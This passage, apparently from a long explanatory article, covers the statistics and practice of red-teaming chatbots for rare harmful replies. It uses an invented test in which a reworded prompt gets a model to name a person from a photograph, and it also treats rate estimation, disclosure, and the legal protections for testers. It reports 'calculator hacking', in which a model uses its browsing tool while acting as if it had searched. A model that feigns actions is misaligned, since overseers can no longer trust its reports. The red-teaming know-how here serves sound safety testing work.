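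A prior meant to be neutral can also influence the result. After ten refusals, the uniform prior gives an average breakthrough rate of 8.3 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice, gives 4.5 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses such conflicts to argue for informative priors when an event has not yet occurred. It also objects to using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. For example, the upper limit is 26 percent for a product with no breakthroughs in ten trials, but about 10 percent for one with five in 100. A buyer who chose by upper limits would pick the product with known breakthroughs, even if the other was probably safer.

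An informative prior is well justified if the tester has real information, such as 100 earlier trials of the same request on the same version. It is much harder to justify if it rests only on a feeling that the company's safeguards are good, because a confident prior can then hide the problem the test was meant to find. A tester who uses an informative prior should choose it before the test and publish the result alongside the one from a uniform prior.

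Priors affect comparisons as well. Bowyer and colleagues use two models' posteriors to calculate the probability that one model is better than the other. The same calculation for wordings D and A, with separate uniform priors, gives an 89 percent probability that D has the higher breakthrough rate. This sounds much more convincing than the p-value of 0.47 from Fisher's test, although both use the same 20 trials.

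Part of the gap arises because the p-value also counts results in which A has both breakthroughs. The rest comes from the prior. Bowyer and colleagues credit Altham (1969) with showing that Fisher's test corresponds to a prior that adds one imaginary breakthrough to A and one imaginary refusal to D. With that prior, the probability that D has the higher rate falls to 76 percent, which is exactly one minus half the p-value. The two imaginary trials more than double the remaining doubt, from 11 to 24 percent. Both calculations also assume that the tester meant to study D from the start. A prior that made all four wordings likely to behave much alike would bring the probability closer to 50 percent.

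## From a few trials to millions of users

Suppose a chatbot does something it shouldn't in one trial out of 10,000. A tester who runs 100 independent trials has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the error (1 − 0.9999^100 = 0.00995). If users send the chatbot a million comparable prompts a day, the error will happen about 100 times a day.

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 100 trials | Average cases in a million prompts |
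|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column gives averages, and the actual counts vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. This produces one harmful reply a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a particular day is 63 percent, because some days have several.

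How serious 100 cases a day would be depends on the behaviour. Badly formatted answers are a nuisance, but naming strangers from photographs could put some of them in danger. The calculation assumes that users' prompts are as likely as the tester's to cause the behaviour, which is seldom true.

### A rare reply or a rare prompt

An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 can arise in two very different ways. The chatbot in the invented test might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the person in any photograph. Or it might always name the person in one photograph out of 10,000, perhaps because that picture appears on many web pages, and never name anyone else. A million uploads of different photographs would produce about 100 breakthroughs either way, but other tests would give different results:

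| Test | Every photograph has a 1 in 10,000 chance | One photograph in 10,000 always works |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, 40 trials | 0.4% chance of at least one breakthrough | 0.01% chance of 40 breakthroughs, otherwise none |
| 40 photographs, one trial each | 0.4% chance of at least one | 0.4% chance of at least one |
| One photograph, 10,000 trials | 63% chance of at least one | 0.01% chance of 10,000, otherwise none |

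Repeating one prompt measures only how much the replies to that prompt vary. Trying many prompts can also reveal some that reliably cause a breakthrough, but only if the tester thinks of them. A tester who writes 40 clever wordings doesn't know what share of users' messages resemble them, so the average breakthrough rate over those 40 doesn't estimate the rate for users.

Angell and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of rarity. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, without using tricks to get round refusals. They collected one reply to each request with the randomness turned off, then 10,000 replies with it on. An automated judge decided which replies were harmful.

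| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures are good evidence that a single refusal proves little, but false positives could inflate the last column. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply to 63 percent of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe.

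The researchers also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick the model being tested. For one hateful request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. That is the highest of 25 estimates, so luck may have inflated it. Even so, rewording often changed the estimated chance by several orders of magnitude, and a tester who repeated the original wording thousands of times would have learned nothing about the effect of rewording it.

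### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small sample of prompts how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger number. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt which has never produced the behaviour may still have a measurable chance of doing so. The steps are:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected after release.
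2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. Here S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Find the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b) / a. (The published formula has a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the previous line.)
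6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of S(ψ) falls in roughly a straight line at high scores.

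In practice, this means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that a tester has measured the first two rows of this table:

| Prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100, measured | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Worst in 1,000, measured | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst in 10,000, forecast | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
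| Worst in 100,000, forecast | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Each value of −ln p is two-thirds of the one above it. The forecast depends heavily on the few measurements at the top of the sample. If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 3,000. The real method fits ten points instead of two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is still sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the sample.

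The same line can also predict the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad reply when users send each of n prompts once. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and it can be high even if each prompt's probability, pᵢ, is small.

For the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with what happened in much larger sets, up to nearly three orders of magnitude larger in the worst-prompt tests. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

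| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some very large misses must have raised the average. The Gumbel method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

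Most of these tests defined the behaviour as one exact sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability directly from the model's word probabilities. A real harmful answer could be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 prompts. They correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

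The method also assumes that the sample and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, though they point out that attackers adapt their prompts to the model. They also did not test forecasts for millions or billions of prompts, because checking them would have cost too much.

### Estimating a rare reply to one prompt

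Jones and colleagues need each prompt's elicitation probability, which takes many samples to measure if it is very small. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had studied a related problem in a much simpler setting, using tiny language models and random strings of tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). They estimated the probability that a random string would make the model output a given token next, and repeated this for many tokens. These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

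The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which deliberately samples cases where the rare outcome is more likely and then gives each one less weight. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton ran it about 4.3 billion times to find the true answers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) later pointed out that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outcomes and so estimates their probability as zero. They also found that the best method depends on whether underestimates are treated as worse than overestimates.

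Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to harmful replies to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then sample from this altered version. The estimate for the original model is the average over all k replies of

h × (probability of the reply from the original model / probability from the altered model)

where h is 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 if not.

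For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the altered model gives one once in ten. In 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those 50 replies, its estimated rate of harmful replies is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who instead sampled 500 replies from the original model would see no harmful reply 95 percent of the time.

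Angell and colleagues report that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They compared their estimates from 1,000 replies with plain-sampling estimates from 10,000, and most were close. The check is weakest for the rarest harmful replies, because a single harmful reply in 10,000 gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out prompts for which plain sampling found no harmful replies.

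The method requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the models behind their chatbots, so outsiders can't use the method on those products. The tests also covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Rare behaviour from prompts and replies alone

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduce a method called RareTrap that does not need the weights. It estimates how often a behaviour reaches a chosen severity across a large collection of artificial prompts. To measure how often replies reach 20,000 tokens, it works like this:

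1. Generate 1,000 prompts from random numbers, using a fixed rule based on a small open model's vocabulary.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test and record the length of each reply.
3. Keep the prompts that produced the longest 10 percent of replies. Make small random changes to the numbers behind them, and reject any new prompt whose reply falls below that cutoff.
4. Repeat the third step with higher cutoffs until enough replies reach 20,000 tokens.
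5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5 percent of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated chance of a reply that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly one prompt in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one such reply on average, and none 29 percent of the time.

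RareTrap's advantage over plain sampling disappears when the behaviour is less rare. RareTrap used 1,900 prompts to estimate that GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens 1.3 percent of the time. Plain sampling would have found about 25 cases with the same number of prompts, enough for a reasonable estimate.

Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four settings and compared it with plain sampling. In every setting, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95 percent confidence interval from plain sampling. They do not claim to have shown that the method is accurate for much rarer behaviour.

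The estimates also depend on how the prompts are generated. Qwen3.8-27B produced extremely repetitive replies about 5 percent of the time when the rule came from one small model, but 0.09 percent of the time when it came from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore say the results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

RareTrap also requires a behaviour that varies by degree. A reply of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but a refusal to name somebody is not obviously a step towards naming them. The tests covered only excessive length and repetition, so it is unclear how well the method would work for breakthroughs of the kind in the invented test.

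### OpenAI's simulated deployments

A company with millions of users can sample their real prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take random past conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then writes the next reply, and automated graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders check a sample of the model's real replies.

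Each real prompt gets one new reply, so the forecast includes rare prompts and rare replies in roughly the proportions that users encounter them. The researchers would need to repeat a prompt to tell whether a rare prompt or a rare reply caused a particular case.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises, for general readers, work on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It gives the median forecast error as a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 out of 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

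Some errors were far larger. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Such differences remained even when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, keeping the model and prompts the same.

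For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

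OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a million messages a day would still produce five cases a day.

Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour requires a higher rate. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. They calculated that a behaviour must occur in about one in 35,000 conversations to appear that often almost every time. At that rate, it would appear 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only 0.5 percent of the time. If the search can miss a behaviour that appears ten times, the behaviour would have to be more common to be found as reliably. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing even once in a million conversations.

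The sample also leaves out conversations with file attachments, presumably including requests like the one in the invented test. It leaves out Temporary Chats too, so it would not include trials that a careful tester ran in them.

Williams and colleagues tried a version that outsiders could copy, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is useful but fairly weak evidence, and the old conversations may not match how people use newer products very well.

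### What a tester with only a browser can use

None of these methods works at full strength through a browser:

| Method | Access needed | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A random sample of prompts, plus word probabilities or many replies to each prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts, each with 100 or more replies if word probabilities are unavailable |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | 500 to 1,000 replies per prompt |
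| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and replies, with a severity score | 200 to 3,700 replies |
| Williams and colleagues, private data | Users' conversations and the unreleased model | Hundreds of thousands of replies |
| Williams and colleagues, WildChat | Public conversations and the API | 100,000 replies per model |

RareTrap comes closest because it needs no inside information, but a person would have to submit thousands of strange prompts in an order that depends on earlier results. The website may also hide the model's reasoning, so the tester could not measure a reply's full length. An outsider with API access could use RareTrap or WildChat, but the results might not apply to the website.

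A browser user can also sample real prompts on a small scale. The tester could choose 100 opening messages from WildChat at random and send each one in a new conversation. If none produced the behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3 percent on its rate for messages like those in WildChat. This result is modest, but 100 invented prompts would not support any limit for real users.

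A tester can't simply add prompts from a deliberate search to such a sample. Adding wording D to a random set of 1,000 prompts because it had already worked would distort the ten highest scores that Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can provide prompts for importance sampling if the researcher can calculate the weights. That requires knowing how likely the search was to pick each prompt, and a person who chooses wordings by intuition can't supply that probability.

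A breakthrough found by hand is more useful to the company as a lead. It can reveal a behaviour that the company's graders do not yet check for, and it provides a real example for testing a new grader. It also gives the company a prompt it can run repeatedly to measure the breakthrough rate. If that rate is anywhere near the 20 percent observed for wording D, plain sampling is enough and importance sampling is unnecessary.

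To estimate how often users encounter the breakthrough, the company must also know how often they send similar prompts:

cases per message = share of messages like this one × breakthrough rate for those messages

Suppose one message in 100,000 asks a similar question about a similar photograph, and the breakthrough rate is 20 percent. There would then be two breakthroughs per million messages. Using the exact interval for wording D, 2.5 to 55.6 percent, the number could be from 0.25 to 5.6 per million. If one message in 1,000 were similar, there would be 100 times as many breakthroughs per million. A hand test provides some evidence about the breakthrough rate but none about the share of messages that are similar, which usually only the company can measure.

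A rate of two cases per million is too low for OpenAI's simulation to measure. A sample of 700,000 conversations would contain only 1.4 cases on average, even if it included attachments. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately include more conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correct for the oversampling. OpenAI could use a breakthrough found by hand to choose those conversations. It could search its records for similar requests, replay several thousand of them with the new model, and multiply the resulting rate by the share of all messages that such requests make up.

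## Separating the search for a breakthrough from its confirmation

In the invented test, the tester was trying to find a wording that worked and measure how often it worked at the same time. The search requires changing things that must stay the same for the measurement, so it is better to find the wording first and then measure its success rate on separate trials.

In the first stage, exploration, the tester may change anything, and the results suggest what to test next but cannot be used to estimate success rates. In the second stage, confirmation, the tester sets the prompt, the conditions, the number of trials, the stopping rule and the definition of success before running new trials.

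The final count excludes the exploratory trials because the tester picked wording D for having done well in them. Suppose D's true breakthrough rate is 5 percent, and 60 new trials produce three breakthroughs. Adding the two breakthroughs from the ten exploratory trials would raise the estimate from 5 to about 7 percent.

Confirming a lead takes hours, so the tester should first look for an ordinary explanation. If the file name or the account's saved memory contains the person's name, there is probably nothing worth confirming.

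### A plan for the invented test

A plan to confirm the lead from wording D could read as follows:

1. **Claim:** with this photograph, wording D produces the person's name more often than wording A.
2. **Conditions:** the exact text of both wordings and the same saved file, in randomised blocks of two with a fresh session for each trial.
3. **Number of trials:** 75 for each wording, with no early stop.
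4. **Success:** the correct full name in the first reply, as judged by two raters who do not know the wording.
5. **Repeats:** only if the upload fails or the reply never finishes. A refusal is a result.
6. **Interruptions:** if the displayed model name changes, the tester stops and reports the completed blocks.
7. **Analysis:** a two-sided Fisher's exact test of D against A.

The tester then deposits a dated copy of the plan where nobody can alter it, so that readers can compare it with the published analysis. Researchers call this preregistration. A tester could still run the trials secretly and register the plan afterwards, so preregistration is better at keeping honest testers from fooling themselves than at protecting readers from fraud.

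If D produced 12 breakthroughs and A produced three, the p-value would be about 0.027. The tester had to multiply the original p-value by four, but would not have to do so here because the plan named D before the new trials began.

If D produced no breakthroughs in 75 trials, the one-sided upper limit on its rate would be about 4 percent. Either the original two breakthroughs were lucky or something, such as the product, had changed since. Those two would still prove that a breakthrough was possible that day. Running the confirmation soon after the exploration makes a product update in between less likely.

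In the second stage, it is simpler to confirm the original finding with the same photograph before trying a new one. A new photograph could make the result apply more widely, but if it produced no breakthroughs, the tester wouldn't know whether the lead was false or just didn't hold for that photograph.

### What the hours buy

A careful trial might take three minutes, including opening a new session, checking the settings, uploading the file and saving the reply. At that rate, the original 40 trials would have taken two hours. A tester with ten hours, not counting the second rater's time, could treat those trials as the exploration, spend 7.5 hours on 75 trials each of A and D, and have half an hour left to write the plan.

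With 75 trials of each wording, Fisher's test has a little over a 70 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5 and 20 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about nine hours. A tester would need 299 trials, or about 15 hours, for a 95 percent chance of seeing behaviour that happens once in 100 trials.

With only five hours for confirmation, the tester can run 100 trials and has to give something up:

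| Plan | What the tester gives up | What the trials can show |
|---|---|---|
| 25 trials of each of the four wordings | Most of the power | A 20% chance of detecting true rates of 5% and 20% in one chosen pair |
| 50 trials each of A and D | Any result for B and C | About a 50% chance of detecting the same difference |
| 100 trials of D | Any comparison | A rate for D; 20 breakthroughs would give a Wilson interval of 13% to 29% |
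| Up to 59 trials of D, stopping at the first breakthrough | Any comparison or simple rate | That the breakthrough can happen again |

Keeping all four wordings is the worst choice, because the test would probably miss even a fourfold difference. Comparing A with D is reasonable only if the tester expects a larger gap. If D's true rate were 25 percent and A's 5 percent, the chance of detecting the difference would rise to about 75 percent.

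The last plan takes at most three hours and has a 95 percent chance of producing a breakthrough if D's true rate is 5 percent. Stopping at the first success does no harm here because the tester claims only that the behaviour is possible. That is the most useful claim many people testing by hand have time to support.

### A record that others can check

A reader who was not in the room needs more than the final count. The record should contain these items for every trial:

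| Item | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Original uploaded file and its hash | Whether the tester used the same file throughout |
| Full conversation | Whether an earlier message supplied the answer |
| Screen recording, starting before the new session opens | How the tester set up the trial |
| Date, time and time zone | Which updates came before or after |
| Account type, plan and country | Which users the result might apply to |
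| Settings for memory, custom instructions and web search | Other sources of the answer |
| Displayed model name, before and after | Whether the product reported a switch |
| Outcome, including refusals and technical failures | Whether the denominator is complete |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the picture from the code. The tester can therefore publish the hash of a private person's photograph and show the photograph only to a trusted checker. A matching hash shows that the checker has the same file, but does not show that the tester uploaded it.

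A good record also lets readers check the number of responses. Pu and colleagues list two model versions, two routes, 50 questions and three runs, which multiply to the 600 responses in their main comparison. If a hand tester planned 150 trials and published 143, readers should be able to find out what happened to the other seven.

Screenshots are the most common evidence from hand tests, and they are weak. Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change the words on a page before capturing it, so the image shows no signs of editing. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out earlier messages, custom instructions or even 60 previous refusals. The model name displayed in it doesn't prove which model answered.

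A continuous recording is harder to fake and shows more of the setup, though a determined person could still stage one. A public link to the conversation, if the product can create one, adds evidence because the text comes from the company's own site. But the link may not show the account's settings, and it can stop working if someone deletes the conversation. The best evidence is a second person getting the same result with a different account.

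### What to publish and what to report first

Publishing everything can harm people. If a prompt reliably makes a public chatbot give dangerous instructions, printing it gives readers a working method for getting them. In the invented test, the prompt's wording may be harmless to print, but the replies contain a private person's name, so the tester should remove the name and the photograph. In a Reuters-style test of sexualised images, the tester can publish the counts without the images.

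A tester who withholds a prompt can still publish the design, the number of trials, the results and a hash of the prompt. The hash commits the tester to the exact wording, which they can reveal after a fix. Somebody could guess a short prompt and check it against the hash, so the tester should add a long string of random characters to the prompt before hashing it, and keep a copy of the full text.

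Testers should report serious failures to the company before publishing them. OpenAI invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities and security flaws, and its bug bounty pays for some reports. Anthropic also accepts reports. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to notify it first and coordinate the timing to prevent harm to customers and others.

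Anthropic's policy also limits researchers to actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability may exist. This could conflict with the confirmation stage, because one good case may prove that a flaw exists, while estimating its rate could take 100 more trials. The policy covers security flaws in information systems, and it is not obvious whether that includes a chatbot naming a stranger. A tester could report the lead, propose the confirmation plan and ask for permission to run it.

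If testers report a result early, the company may block the exact wording in the report, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce the result. It makes sense to finish the confirmation first when the behaviour is embarrassing but not dangerous, but if people could get hurt, testers should tell the company immediately, even if that ruins the experiment.

### Handing the confirmation to a program

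Confirmation is repetitive, so browser automation is better suited to it than to exploration. A program can follow the random order exactly, wait the same time between trials and save every reply. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts per three hours. At that rate, 299 trials would take about six hours unattended, compared with 15 hours by hand.

Automated labelling can also work well, at least for simple answers. Wang and colleagues had people review 1,280 replies from the lowest-scoring runs, and the reviewers agreed with the software 98.7 percent of the time. Most of the benchmarks had multiple-choice or numerical answers, which are much easier to label than an edited photograph or a hint at someone's name.

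The program may also change what the tester is measuring. A company that suspects a bot could show a CAPTCHA, slow the replies or block the account, and fast requests are more likely to reach a usage limit. These problems are less likely when testing by hand, because a person who spends three minutes on each trial sends only 60 prompts in three hours.

Before switching to automated trials, the tester could alternate 20 trials by hand with 20 by program and compare the displayed model name, error messages, reply length and how the file uploads. This might reveal an obvious difference, but it would reveal very little about a rare breakthrough, because both sets could easily contain none. It is safest to run both wordings by program and describe the result as a finding about automated sessions.

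### Terms of service and legal protection

A company's terms of service are a contract with the account holder, and a tester who breaks them can lose the account. These terms may restrict browser automation even for research, so Wang and colleagues released their software with guidance to limit the request rate, follow the applicable terms and laws, and avoid collecting sensitive data. Testing by hand avoids the rules on automation but may still break rules about what users can ask.

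*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that terms typically become stricter over time, and that some already block academic tests of sensitive uses such as police interviews. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

US law only partly protects testers. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing a tester or closing an account.

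Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The exemption would have covered research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased or sexually explicit outputs. The Copyright Office denied the request in October 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Its head, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the obstacles to the research came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

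In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomes this reasoning as a clarification that the research techniques in question don't violate section 1201. But testers can still have their accounts banned, which is the more likely problem for someone testing by hand.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening account bans. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose one that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, but only if they showed that they had met its conditions. Companies could adopt much of this without a law by publishing what testers may do, where to report a wide range of harms,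 and a promise not to retaliate.

HackerOne launched a voluntary safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), adopters promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a tester has to check whether the company behind the chatbot has signed up. For borderline cases, HackerOne advises researchers to ask before they test.

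OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on the framework, but their existing programmes suggest possible objections. OpenAI selects the outside red-teamers in its network and assigns their work, and Anthropic wants to control when findings are disclosed. A company could reasonably say that it can't distinguish an honest tester from an attacker who claims to be one, since both send the same prompts. Testers could partly address this by registering a plan and an account with the company in advance, but the company could then treat that account differently from an ordinary user's.

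Proposals for deeper access raise the same conflict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside AI companies, warns that granting access too quickly could expose sensitive systems. It recommends controls such as vetting, activity logs and company-managed devices, but warns that overly strict terms could stop evaluators from following up on unexpected findings.

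Recent bills do little for members of the public who test AI products through a browser. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. Disclose.io, a group that campaigns on security research, found in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that none of the ten state measures would make researchers liable for anything or provide a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. It expects the bills to give companies another reason to refuse ambiguous requests about security. If it is right, people who test those requests by hand may see more refusals even when the model's capabilities have not changed.
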